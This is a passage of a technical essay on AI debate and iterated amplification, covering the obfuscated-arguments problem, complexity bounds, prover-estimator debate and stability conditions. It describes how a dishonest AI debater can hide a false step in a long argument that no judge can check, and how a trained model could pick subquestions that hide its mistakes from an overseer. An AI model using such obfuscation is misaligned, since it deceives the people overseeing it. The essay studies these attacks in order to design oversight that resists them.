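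Alice can split any statement S in this way by picking a new statement P and claiming P ⇒ S and (P ⇒ S) ⇒ S. Both claims are true if S is true, and exactly one is false if S is false. To find the false one, you have to determine whether P is true.

After ten levels, the tree has 1,024 leaves, only one of which is false. If Bob picks a branch at random each time, he reaches the false leaf with probability 1/1,024. Even if he knew enough to pick the right branch 90% of the time, he would reach the false leaf in only 35% of debates, because he would have to pick correctly ten times in a row. The full tree would need 1,023 different statements like A, B and C, but a debate follows one path, so Alice has to think of only ten.

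The rule that debaters give up points to choose a branch puts Bob at a further disadvantage. Suppose he loses 1 point for each choice and wins 100 points for exposing a false leaf. He would lose 10 points over the ten choices, while a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning 100 is worth about a tenth of a point. He does better by declining to choose, as a dishonest opponent would when faced with a sound argument.

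Bob can at least explain his position consistently. Under the rules, he can say that A has a 50% chance of being true, and that if A is true then A ⇒ F has no chance of being true. The judge can then see that Bob thinks the two claims can't both be true, but this doesn't help anyone find the false one.

### The factors of RSA-2048

Another illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors apart from itself. Bob, who is honest, says it does. He applies a primality test, which can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, and gives a proof that the test works. The proof consists of a lemma and the claim that the lemma implies the test is always right when it identifies a number as composite.

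Alice says that RSA-2048 has no such factors. She picks a number X and claims that no prime factor lies below X and none lies above it, choosing X so that the two claims seem equally likely. Bob knows that at least one of them is false, but not which. If he could always tell, he could factor RSA-2048 by repeatedly halving the range in which its smaller factor might lie. That factor is less than 2¹⁰²⁴, so about 1,024 correct choices would be enough.

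RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number, was still unfactored on 1 December 2026, according to the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?*, which listed the public record as an 896-bit number. The belief that factoring is hard is less secure than in 2020. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the algorithms. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that the weaknesses affect a different family of systems, 256-bit elliptic curves, and says that RSA "might" be fine as a stopgap. A fast public method for factoring would invalidate this example but not the logic example.

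Barnes and Christiano didn't think the RSA example would cause real trouble for debate. Alice can copy Bob's complaint and say that his proof contains a mistake she can't locate. But Bob may be able to persuade the judge that finding a mistake in a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. Alice's failure to find a mistake would then count in favour of Bob's proof, while his failure to find a factor wouldn't count in favour of her argument. Bob's proof is also short enough that one reader asked why the judge couldn't check all of it.

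Judges could learn to reject arguments that depend on a notoriously hard computation. Barnes and Christiano worried more about the physics arguments, which have no such obvious feature for judges to look for. They also pointed out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years, even when nobody was trying to hide the error.

### Why the judge can't tell the difference

In the logic example, Alice could use the same rule from the top down to defend a true statement. She would get 1,024 leaves that look just like those in the tree for a false statement, except that all of them would be true. A judge who checks one random leaf will find it true every time in the honest tree and 1,023 times out of 1,024 in the dishonest one.

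The judge can't tell from the debaters' statements whether a long argument is sound or obfuscated. Either way, one debater says the argument is long but sound, and the other says it probably contains a mistake but admits to not knowing where. If the judge accepts long arguments whenever the final leaf is correct, obfuscated arguments will usually win, but if the judge rejects them, correct answers that need long arguments will lose.

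Scoring debaters on the probabilities they state doesn't solve this problem. On average, a debater who honestly gives each leaf a 1 in 1,024 chance of being wrong scores better than one who claims near certainty. But the false leaf comes up so rarely that the difference would take thousands of debates to show. And a judge who wrongly rejected one true leaf in a thousand would reject about as many true leaves as false ones.

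Barnes and Christiano looked for other signs that an argument is obfuscated. An obfuscated argument usually isn't the reason the debater believes the answer, if the debater believes it at all. But an honest expert often reaches an answer through shortcuts and intuition, then has to construct a different argument that a layperson can follow. Obfuscated arguments are also long and depend on every step being right, but the same is true of many honest arguments.

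One commenter suggested that the honest debater should start a debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. That would work if the debater could explain what seems wrong with the argument. But the debater might only have a feeling, from working on many physics problems, that the approach is messy. On AXRP, Barnes said that a mechanics argument might look fishy to her if it avoided energy, since energy arguments are generally simpler. In quantum physics, she would have no idea what a reasonable strategy looks like. A judge who knows little physics would have the same problem with mechanics.

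An honest debater defending a long argument has a similar difficulty. The judge should trust the argument if the opponent would have found any flaw in it, but the opponent might have missed one, or the debater may not know whether the opponent would have found it. Even a debater who does know might know only from experience with many similar arguments, which is hard to convey in a debate.

### What bounded debaters can establish

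The theorems about PSPACE and, with cross-examination, NEXP still hold because they assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always find the false leaf. NEXP is like NP, except that the proof of a "yes" answer can be exponentially long and checking it can take exponential time.

Barnes and Christiano expected trained models to have limited computing power. They hoped that models would still develop clever ways of representing a problem, and that debaters could unpack just the parts a judge needed to see, even if the full argument in human terms was exponentially long. They came to think this was too optimistic. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, they conclude, we can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA.

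MA is short for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin writes out a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time, using random choices if he wants. A yes-or-no problem is in MA if two conditions hold:

- When the answer is "yes", some proof makes Arthur accept with probability at least ⅔.
- When the answer is "no", every proof makes him accept with probability at most ⅓.

Arthur can repeat the check to make his chance of error as small as he likes. MA contains NP, where the checker doesn't need randomness, and PSPACE contains MA.

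For debate, this means that we can trust roughly what the debaters could write out in full. A commenter proposed that each debater write a complete argument at the start and the other quote any passage that seemed unsupported. This avoids the problem, but it loses the time saved by following a single path, because it takes longer as the argument grows. Barnes and Christiano point out that if there is enough computing power to check every step, the debaters could write out their proofs and let a model trained to imitate a human check them, without any debate.

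A long argument can also be trustworthy if its conclusion would survive a few mistakes, as in the spot checks that Chen, Kalai and Xi proposed. Suppose the conclusion can be false only if at least 10% of the leaves are false. Checking 44 leaves at random then gives a 99% chance of finding a false one, however large the tree is. If a single false leaf among 1,024 is enough to make the conclusion false, a 99% chance of finding it requires checking 1,014 leaves. Later debate rules are designed to use this robustness.

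Debate restricted in this way could still be useful. At one minute per step, a person would need about eight years of full-time work to check an argument with a million steps, but the argument might be small compared with the computation used to train a model. Barnes and Christiano nevertheless believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small enough or robust enough.

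The existence condition can hold even when debate fails in this way. For example, there is a short, checkable argument that RSA-2048 is composite, but answerability fails because neither debater can tell whether there is a prime factor below X, or whether A is true. Amplification has a similar problem when a decomposition includes questions that the model can't answer, but in debate, a dishonest debater has an incentive to choose such a decomposition to hide a bad argument. The same freedom to choose how to split the question also helps an honest debater find a good argument.

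Answerability can fail for an honest argument too. Suppose a model trusts a rule of thumb because it worked well throughout training. On AXRP, Barnes explained how the model might defend the rule in a debate. It would state how well the rule did on each half of the training data and invite its opponent to challenge either figure. The debate could keep halving the data, as in the prime-counting game, until it reached a single example that the judge could check. But neither debater is likely to remember how the rule did on each part of the data, so the opponent wouldn't know which figure to challenge. Barnes concluded that debate would need to be combined with another method to elicit this kind of knowledge.

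## The same problem in amplification

Amplification has no dishonest debater, but H can accidentally split a question just as badly. When a reader asked in the comments on Barnes and Christiano's post why obfuscated arguments would matter for amplification, Barnes replied that amplification has an equivalent problem when X can't answer some of the subquestions. She added that the resulting tree may give a wrong answer, and that an overseer who doesn't unpack the whole tree can't always distinguish it from a well-split one whose answer is right.

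Barnes called this the short version and said she planned to post about it soon. The fuller post apparently never appeared. A later commenter couldn't find it, asked whether it was still a draft, and got no public reply.

The closest substitute is a November 2021 comment by Christiano answering the question *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?* He said that the limits on the size of amplification's trees basically mirror the limits on debate's trees. A tree can still be arbitrarily large compared with what the overseer could handle, but its size now seems to be bounded by what the model can do. He had discussed some of these issues before 2018, when it was unclear whether they would require a fundamental change or only some adjustments.

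Neither of them gave an example for amplification, but we can construct one with RSA-2048. Suppose H wants to know whether the number is prime, and knows only the definition of a prime. If the number is composite, it has a prime factor below 2¹⁰²⁴. So H asks X whether the lower half of that range contains a factor, and whether the upper half does. Alice used much the same split to trap Bob, but H is asking in good faith.

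X can't answer either question. It may still have learned to answer "no" about narrow ranges, because almost none of them contain a factor. If X generalizes this to the two halves, H concludes that RSA-2048 is prime. An H who had heard of primality tests would have asked the same X for the steps of one and got the right answer.

### A tree with 1,024 subclaims

Barnes and Christiano's logic example can also illustrate the problem in amplification with exact numbers. A false statement F depends on 1,024 leaves, exactly one of which is false. X has no information about which one, so it assigns each leaf a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being true, or about 99.9%.

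If X has to answer yes or no, its best answer for every leaf is "yes". H sees two yeses and answers "yes" to the claim above them, X learns that answer, and this repeats at each level up to F. In this tree, every false claim above the leaves has exactly one false claim directly below it, so the false claims form a single path of 11 among 2,047 claims. X is wrong about F, the only claim H cared about, but its average accuracy would not reveal this because it is right about 99.5% of the claims.

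X could report probabilities instead. If H treats the subanswers as independent and multiplies them, the estimates come out like this:

| Leaves below the claim | Estimate from multiplying | Chance the claim holds if one of the 1,024 leaves is false | Chance if all are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 256 | 78% | 75% | 100% |
| 512 | 61% | 50% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 37% | 0% | 100% |

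Multiplying the probabilities causes little error near the bottom of the tree but a serious error at the top, where H receives 61% for each half and gets 37% for F. The correct figure is zero, because one of the halves must be false. But X could have the same 99.9% confidence in each leaf of an honest argument with 1,024 true leaves. H would get 37% for that argument too, and couldn't tell the two arguments apart from the subanswers.

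H could ask whether the second half can be true if the first half is. In debate, Bob volunteers that the two claims can't both hold. In amplification, H has to think to ask, and X can answer only if it already has another reason to believe that F is false. In that case, H could have asked X about F directly. H would then be in the same position as the judge in an obfuscated debate, with a direct answer of "no" and a long argument for "yes" that has no visible mistake.

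Checking a few leaves isn't enough to reliably tell a sound tree from a flawed one. Li and colleagues consider a checker who can see the whole tree, has an honest helper, and can ask for human judgments on m leaves. If the conclusion needs all n leaves to be true, then for any such checker there is a flawed tree that the checker accepts with a probability at most m/n below that for the sound tree. With 10 checks among 1,024 leaves, the difference is less than 1 percentage point. A checker who wants to be right at least 90% of the time, whether the tree is sound or flawed, needs at least 820 checks.

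Li and colleagues prove this for debate. Extending it to amplification is a fairly safe inference, because H sees only a small piece of the tree and has no such helper. The result assumes that asking for a human judgment is the only way to learn whether a leaf is true. An overseer who could recognise a suspicious style of argument might do better.

### Letting the model answer "I don't know"

X wouldn't have to guess if it could admit ignorance. The question mark in the 2018 experiments resembled such an admission, but the hand-written program playing H produced it, and X only learned to predict when it would appear. Christiano and colleagues left these cases out of X's accuracy scores because a question mark is easy to predict and doesn't show that X has mastered the task.

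In the shortest-route task, for example, H finds the distance between two points by asking X for the first step. If the network has no link to the point X names, H returns "?". If the link exists but the point is on a longer route, H doesn't detect the error, so it asks for the remaining distance and adds one. H therefore returns "?" only for errors it can detect, and an obfuscated tree contains no errors of that kind.

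X would be more useful if it reported its uncertainty. Asked about each half of the range for RSA-2048, X would answer "I don't know" both times. H would get no answer instead of a wrong one, and would learn that this was a bad way to split the question. H could then try another way, as someone might ask about syrup and brine if a model can't answer how much salt dissolves in a litre of water.

This doesn't help at the bottom of the logic tree, where X is 99.9% sure of every leaf. A model that said "I don't know" at that level of confidence would rarely answer anything. Doubt has to accumulate on the way up the tree instead. Suppose any estimate below 90% becomes "I don't know". Multiplying the leaf confidences gives 94% for a claim that rests on 64 leaves, which passes, and 88% for a claim that rests on 128, which becomes "I don't know".

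H would then never accept F, but it would never accept the honest argument with 1,024 true leaves either, since that argument produces the same numbers. H would accept the honest argument only if X were about 99.99% sure of each leaf. Barnes and Christiano thought it was probably unreasonable to expect even 99% from a human judge. Allowing "I don't know" therefore prevents confident wrong answers, but it also blocks true conclusions that depend on many slightly uncertain steps.

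Debate can make the same sacrifice. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal version of the answerability condition. A decomposition meets it if a single model from some class correctly answers the original question, every subquestion and every leaf, on all but a small fraction of inputs. Under the paper's rules, an honest debater whose decomposition meets this condition can still lose if small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims would overturn the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their rules provide no way to distinguish true arguments this fragile from false ones.

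### Stumbling on a bad decomposition

A dishonest debater looks for questions that nobody can answer. Nobody in standard amplification has a reason to do this, because H asks subquestions to get help and H′ copies H. In her interview with Filan, Barnes discussed a related worry, that a model might find arguments that convince people when they shouldn't. She said that if such a problem exists, "debate will have it and IDA [iterated amplification] might have it", and that we are more likely to avoid it by luck with amplification. The same reasoning seems to apply to obfuscated decompositions, though she didn't say so.

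Amplification needs more luck as the tree grows. Suppose H chooses a good split 99% of the time, and otherwise asks something X can't answer, so X has to guess and is wrong half the time. A tree with 1,024 leaves has 1,023 splits, so about ten of them will be bad. If the conclusion depends on every split and the errors are independent, the chance that every guess is right is about 0.6%. These figures are invented, but they show that good faith isn't much protection when a very large tree has no redundancy.

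Accidents should at least be easier to detect than sabotage. If several people split the same question in different ways, their accidents will often happen in different places, and their final answers will disagree. This works less well when people share a blind spot. Everyone who knows only the definition of a prime is likely to look for factors, so ten such people asked about RSA-2048 may all make the same mistake.

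Amplification can also produce the kind of obfuscated arguments a dishonest debater would make on purpose, even if no one intends to deceive. If members of HCH try a huge number of decompositions and keep whichever one supports an answer most convincingly, they select for arguments in which they can't find a flaw. Some of those will be sound and some will be obfuscated.

Training can cause this problem more directly. If X takes over choosing the subquestions and learns to do so by imitating H, it should pick up H's habit of asking for help. If X is instead rewarded whenever H accepts the final answer, it gains by choosing subquestions that hide its mistakes. An adversarial Questioner, rewarded for exposing inconsistencies, could cause the opposite problem by asking about things the Answerer doesn't know. The Answerer's guesses might then contradict one another even though its original answer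 was right.

### What it costs to let a model choose

Li and colleagues separate the conditions an honest debater needs to win under their debate rules. There must be a decomposition tree for which the debater can, in a reasonable time, both work out how each question splits (the finding condition) and answer every question in the tree (the answerability condition). The tree must also not be too sensitive to errors in individual subanswers.

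The first two are easier for a model that chooses its own splits. It may have learned a primality test that H has never heard of, and it can probably predict better than H which questions it can answer, since H finds out only by asking. Letting the model choose is therefore a clear gain if the model is honest.

Under the original debate rules, though, an honest Bob also has to find the mistake in a dishonest Alice's tree, and Alice chose the questions in that tree. Li and colleagues point out that finding a flawed subproblem may take far more computation than creating one, as with the two ranges of possible factors for RSA-2048.

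Together with Barnes's reply, this suggests a tradeoff, although neither she nor Christiano describes it as one. When a person chooses how to split a question, X only has to be able to answer what that person asks, but the person may never think of the right questions. A competing model is much more likely to think of them, but the honest side then also has to deal with questions chosen because nobody can answer them. This second situation arises both in debate and in amplification with a Questioner trained by self-play.

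The exchange is worse for some questions than for others. On RSA-2048, a person who knows only the definition of a prime does no better than a dishonest debater, because both ask about ranges of factors. An honest debater can at least show the judge a primality test. On the physics problems, a person working in good faith might never have thought of the dishonest debaters' confusing subclaims, so the freedom to choose subclaims does more harm there. How often each case occurs is an empirical question, and the answer also depends on whether the debate's rules can make an unanswerable split a losing move.

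## Debate rules that resist obfuscation and what they require

### Writing out the whole argument

A debater can't hide a mistake behind unanswerable questions if the rules require them to write out every step of the argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes a game much like the one for circuits. Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a human could check one by one, Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge decides the winner by checking that step.

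In tasks such as drafting a legal contract, a misplaced comma can cost millions. Every passage matters, but paying experts to read a whole contract for each training example would be far too expensive. In the debate, the experts judge only the passage that Bob disputes.

Suppose that checking the whole argument would take T steps, and that each question to the human has length l. The costs are then roughly as follows:

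| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Work for an honest debater | T log T |
| Computation for the judge | l log T |
| Human judgments | A fixed number, however large T is |

An honest debater who stays within this budget wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. To find a mistake, Bob goes through Alice's steps and compares each one with what he expects a human to say about it, which requires no special insight.

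People often disagree, so a realistic version has to allow for noisy judgments. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. She leaves out one study because of a methodological flaw, and predicts that three-quarters of people would agree about the flaw. If Bob disputes her prediction, human raters judge the question, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to three-quarters.

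This version works well only if small errors in those predictions don't add up to a large error in the conclusion. Specifically, for some number K, changing the probabilities of the human answers by at most δ must change the probability of the final verdict by less than Kδ. The number of human judgments the judge needs grows with K², so the method saves effort only when K is well below √T. Even a fixed number of judgments can be large. With K = 1, the judge draws about 20 million samples to settle one disputed step under the published rules, though constants in such proofs are usually far from the best possible.

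These rules solve the obfuscation problem by placing stricter requirements on the decomposition. Alice needs an argument tree small enough to write out in full, and both debaters must accurately predict human judgment on every step. For a large program, Alice would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

Many things a model learns, such as rules of thumb from its training data, may have no supporting argument short enough to write out in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that powerful systems may do fast computations that have no transcript of polynomial length that a human could check. They leave open whether any debate rules could handle those computations while keeping the honest debater's work manageable.

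### What recursion would save

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a compromise in which Alice writes a short argument that uses the model's own shortcuts, and expands a shortcut only if Bob disputes it. Suppose the short argument has T steps, and each step expands into T steps that a human could check. The full argument then has T² steps. With recursion, Alice writes only 2T steps, because she writes the first T, Bob picks one, she expands it into another T, and Bob picks one of those for the judge.

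If T is 1,000, that is 2,000 steps instead of a million. With a third level, it would be 3,000 steps instead of a billion.

The saving disappears if Alice can use steps that neither debater knows how to check. She could divide the possible factors of RSA-2048 into 1,000 ranges and claim that each contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but neither debater knows which, so Bob may have to see all 1,000 expansions, which takes T² steps again. Recursion therefore removes the need for a short written argument, but requires the debaters to be able to answer every question in the part they do write.

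*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also suggests a way for Bob to test whether Alice is bluffing. Bob chooses two large primes, multiplies them, and asks a copy of Alice, which hasn't seen the debate, about the factors of the product. He already knows the answer. If the copy gets it wrong, Bob can continue the debate on his question, where he can recognise every false claim. If the copy gets it right, Alice has shown that she can answer such questions, and Bob has to dispute a step in her original argument.

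Bob's hidden knowledge is a trapdoor. For the method to work, Bob must be able to write questions whose answers he knows, and Alice must be unable to tell them from the questions that come up in real debates. Otherwise, she could answer the planted questions honestly and bluff on the others.

Some questions don't have trapdoors. A cryptographic hash function h turns any input into a scrambled output, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards. Suppose the question gives x and asks for a w that makes h(x, w) equal to a fixed target, such as a string of zeros. To make a question whose answer he knows, Bob would have to do the same impractical search as Alice.

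A trapdoor becomes possible if the question is changed slightly to include the target y. Bob can then pick x and w at random, compute y = h(x, w), and ask for w. The target looks random to anyone who doesn't know w. The freedom to choose the target seems to make the difference, but the post doesn't find a general rule. One condition that would guarantee trapdoors would also require debaters to solve the reverse of every problem. That requirement is unreasonable because it is easy to tell whether a network has a short path between two points, but very hard in general to tell whether it has a long one that never visits the same point twice.

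A commenter asked why the fresh copy of Alice couldn't say "I don't know". One of the researchers replied that this would count against her only if the planted question was about as hard as the original, and that they had no useful way to formalise similar difficulty. Outside mathematics, it is even less clear what a planted question would look like. Bob would have trouble making up a confusing claim about icebergs that has a known answer and is as hard for Alice as her own claims.

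### Making Alice find the error

In the original recursive debate, Alice can win with a false argument because Bob has to find the mistake. Prover-estimator debate puts this burden on Alice instead. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares an obfuscated argument to a program whose author put all the logic into one giant function. The program is probably full of bugs, but even its author doesn't know where they are.

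Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Each round goes like this:

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. Bob says how likely the subclaims are to be true, including how they depend on one another.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the current claim for the next round.

Suppose Alice again claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob no longer has to know where the factor is. He can give each subclaim a 50% chance of being true and add that they can't both be true. Alice then has to say which probability is too high or too low. She doesn't know, so on average she gains nothing by guessing.

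The scoring also tests whether Bob is consistent. If Bob gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, but his probabilities for its subclaims imply 90%, Alice can gain 0.7 times that round's stake on average by saying 20% was too low, and would lose the same amount by saying it was too high. In the last round, the human's judgment replaces Bob's probabilities. The stakes grow each round, so if Bob starts with a lie and later tells the truth, he loses more than he gained from the lie.

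Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about these rules. Both use ρ, which measures how much errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion, and d, the number of levels.

The completeness result applies to an honest Alice who can answer every question in her decomposition, provided the decomposition is stable enough. On all but a small fraction of questions, she can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any Bob.

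The soundness result limits what Alice can gain by lying. For any strategy she uses, there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff to at most

(share of questions Alice answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is an error term that Bob can shrink by doing more computation. If Alice answers only 60% of questions correctly, she gets at most 60% of the honest payoff plus η. She therefore does better by being honest, even though the game doesn't identify the truth in every single debate.

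The soundness proof starts with a rough guess at Bob's probabilities and adjusts them whenever Alice's strategy could distinguish them from the true answers by more than a small margin. It needs only a limited number of adjustments, which shows that a fairly small computation can produce good enough probabilities. But nobody can run this procedure, because every adjustment uses the true answers, so training would have to find such a Bob some other way.

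Bob's strategy in the proof also depends on Alice's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he has time to respond to her current strategy.

The bound on Bob's size contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split, because he has to represent every combination of true and false answers. With ten subclaims, this factor alone is over a billion. The theorem is therefore practical only when each split has few subclaims.

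Bob also needs to know roughly what Alice knows. When a commenter asked what happens if Alice can see a flaw that Bob can't, Irving replied that the method needs "some kind of 'B knows what A knows' invariant". Two copies of one model may meet this requirement, but a stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

### How stability works

The honest payoff depends on stability because a dishonest Bob can spread a large error over many subclaims. Suppose Alice's conclusion is true and requires all of its 100 subclaims to be true. Bob says the conclusion is certainly false, but gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true. His probabilities are consistent, since he can say that exactly one subclaim is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. Alice knows he is completely wrong about the conclusion, but she can contest only one subclaim, where he is wrong by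 one percentage point.

With one level of splitting and stakes set for ρ = 2, Alice would earn 0.25 against an honest Bob but only 0.01 against this one.

Here is the formal condition in the July 2026 revision. Take the correct answers to the subclaims, and let Bob choose any joint probabilities that give each subclaim at most a probability ε of coming out wrong. The decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every such choice,

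probability that the conclusion comes out wrong ≤ ρε.

Now suppose all 100 subclaims are true and Bob lowers each from certainty to 99%, so ε is 1%. The effect depends on how the subclaims combine:

| When the conclusion fails | Bob's most damaging choice | Largest fall in the conclusion's probability | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any subclaim is false | Exactly one subclaim, picked at random, is false | 100 points | 100 |
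| 50 or more subclaims are false | There is a 2% chance that 50 subclaims, picked at random, are false | 2 points | 2 |

Bob can't do better than 2 points in the second case. With 100 subclaims that each have a 1% chance of being false, the average number of false ones is 1. If 50 or more were false over 2% of the time, the average would be greater than 1.

If the errors were independent, the conclusion that needs every subclaim would still have a 37% chance of being true (0.99¹⁰⁰). Bob can reduce that chance to zero by making sure the errors never coincide. For the conclusion that tolerates 49 false subclaims, he instead makes the errors happen together.

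The main theorem in the first version of the paper did not account for this. It limited how far Bob could change each subclaim's conditional probability, meaning its probability given the answers to the earlier subclaims. Chen, Li and Xun, who are now co-authors, found the error and fixed it by limiting the change in each subclaim's overall probability instead.

In the second row of the table, each subclaim has only a 1% chance of being false, but if the first is false, the chance that the second is false jumps to about 49%. The old definition would have excluded Bob's choice because of that jump. If every conditional probability had to stay within one percentage point of certainty, the chance that 50 or more subclaims were false would be below 10⁻⁷⁰. The old definition could therefore make an argument look far more stable than it was.

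Under the corrected definition, ρ is never greater than the number of subclaims q, because the conclusion can't be wrong unless at least one subclaim is. Debate's advantage over searching the whole tree depends on how far ρ is below q. A tree of depth d has qᵈ leaves to search, while the reward for honesty shrinks only with ρᵈ⁺¹. If every split has two parts and both must be true, ρ and q are both 2, and debate has no advantage over a full search.

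### Useful answers and safe answers

The soundness result holds even if a dishonest Alice chooses a fragile decomposition full of questions nobody can answer, because the proof assumes nothing about her decomposition. If a question has no stable argument, Alice may fail to earn a good payoff for the right answer, but she still can't earn one by lying. This is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that stability is necessary for usefulness but not for safety. Designers can also monitor Alice's average payoff, which stays low when training fails to produce honest answers with good enough arguments.

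This kind of safety concerns only average rewards, requires a well-trained Bob, and assumes that the human judgments at the leaves are correct.

Alice needs only one stable decomposition, even if every other way of splitting the question is fragile. In code review, she could supply enough tests to show that the program probably works, even if Bob has doubts about any one of them. Brown-Cohen and Irving say that taking a majority vote over the evidence can make arguments stable when each human judgment has enough independent evidence behind it. The method comes from John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts.

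But then someone has to know that the evidence is independent. Three studies that all rely on the same faulty dataset provide much less support than three separate ones. If a designer wrongly assumes independence and rebuilds the argument around majority votes, the new argument may have a different answer from the old one, so safety depends on the assumption too.

Evidence for each leaf also isn't enough to make an argument stable under the corrected definition. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 points to hold, and each point holds if at least two of three studies support it. Bob can say that one random point fails because two of its three studies are wrong. Each of the 300 studies then has less than a 1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to fail, so ρ is 150. A stable argument also has to survive the loss of some of the 100 points.

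Irving points out that stability is too easy to achieve without answerability. Mathematicians can re-encode a problem with a lot of redundancy, but the debaters may have no idea whether the new claims are true. Alice needs a stable decomposition that she can answer throughout.

### Letting Bob choose at random

The rules that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 use stability more directly. Alice splits the claim and says which subclaims are true. Bob can then win at once by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors, or he can pick a subclaim at random for the next round. He calculates the probabilities for that choice from how the subclaims combine, and he doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

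Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding one of these errors by picking from the 66 at random. If Alice had said that only 50 papers support the claim, she might be wrong about just one of them, and his chance could be as low as 1 in 50. Under these rules, Bob could object that such a narrow majority is too sensitive to a single error.

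In each round, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of moving from a false claim to another false claim below it, so over d levels he reaches a false leaf with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With 99 papers per split, three levels and ρ = 4, the full tree has 970,299 leaves, but Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer in each debate. Repeating the debate 293 times gives him a 99% chance of catching it, with at most one human judgment per debate. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate needs only one human judgment for the same tree, but Alice would have to write out the whole tree.

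These rules handle exactly the same stable problems as prover-estimator debate, with better guarantees. They work on each question, not just on average, and each debater's honest strategy is best whatever the other does.

Better rules probably can't remove the need for stability. Li and colleagues prove that any checker needs on the order of ρᵈ human judgments, even if it has access to the whole tree and help from an honest Bob. The proof assumes that the only way to learn how a human would judge a leaf is to ask a human. Proof systems in computer science can sometimes do better by using the code of the computation they are checking, but nobody has such code for human judgment.

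Barnes and Christiano's logic example violates this limit. Every split in it has ρ = 2, so ten levels require on the order of 2¹⁰ judgments, as many as there are leaves.

### How much the result changed

In a 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes said she was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that use recursive decomposition. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading.

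Jacob Pfau, who works on debate, asked why. He suggested that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments should change their views significantly on learning that the problem affects only completeness, the ability of honest arguments to win. Barnes replied that she had always seen it as a completeness problem. The original post was about how to tell certain honest arguments from dishonest ones, and it didn't rule out that a judge could be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She didn't think the new rules solved the examples in that post.

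They disagreed partly about what people had believed beforehand. Rejecting all long arguments is safe but gives up most of what debate was for. The new rules can reward some very long arguments without rewarding obfuscated ones, which improves on both that policy and the requirement to write everything out. But Barnes is right about the original examples, as the logic tree shows. Arguments that fail if any step is wrong are still a problem, and many mathematical proofs have that form.

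Brown-Cohen and Irving say that their result doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments. Barnes thought it plausible that the honest side in her physics debates had used the wrong tactics and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. But she also mentions Christiano's counterexample of a model that learns to translate without seeing paired translations. The model might learn what a sentence means without having a compact, stable argument for that meaning.

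She also describes another kind of rule, which would let judges trust some long, fragile arguments by distinguishing those where the debaters could find a flaw if there were one from those where they couldn't. In a proof that a primality test works, the debaters understand the mathematics well enough to spot a false lemma quickly, even though the proof needs every step. They have no such understanding of the factors of RSA-2048. Prover-estimator debate doesn't make this distinction, since it treats an argument as risky because of how its parts combine, whether or not the debaters could find a flaw in it.

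### Whether amplification has a similar guarantee

Nobody seems to have proved a comparable result for amplification. The theorems of Brown-Cohen and colleagues cover only debate.

Amplification and prover-estimator debate both train a model to be consistent from one level of the tree to the next. Amplification trains X to give the answer that H would reach by combining X's subanswers, and prover-estimator debate penalises Bob when his probability for a claim doesn't match his probabilities for its subclaims. But debate rewards Alice for finding the places where Bob is wrong, whereas amplification checks X on whatever questions come up in training.

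Stability would still help amplification. Suppose H's splits are all ρ-stable, X is wrong about each leaf with probability at most ε, and X learns H's combined answers perfectly. The chance of error grows by at most a factor of ρ at each level, so after d levels it is at most ρᵈε. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a 0.1% error rate at the leaves becomes at most 6.4% at the top. If every split instead needed all 100 of its subclaims to be right, the same error rate could make the final answer unreliable after two levels.

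This simple bound is much weaker than the guarantee for debate. It requires X to be accurate on every leaf and doesn't cover cases where H asks a question that X can't answer. Prover-estimator debate gives Alice little reward for a split that includes such a question, but standard amplification would still train X on the resulting answer. Designers could add a model that earns rewards by finding errors in X's probabilities, but that model would be an opponent much like Alice.

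The closest result without an opponent is the spot-checking method of Chen and colleagues. The version that needs the fewest human judgments uses a number proportional to 1/ε, if the outcome survives errors in a fraction ε of them. This version assumes that a cheating model has only polynomial time. Another of their methods needs just one query, but the answers must follow a simple algebraic formula, a condition that suits a database better than human judgment.

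Some condition of this sort is unavoidable. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-model method can work for every computation that relies on outside judgments.

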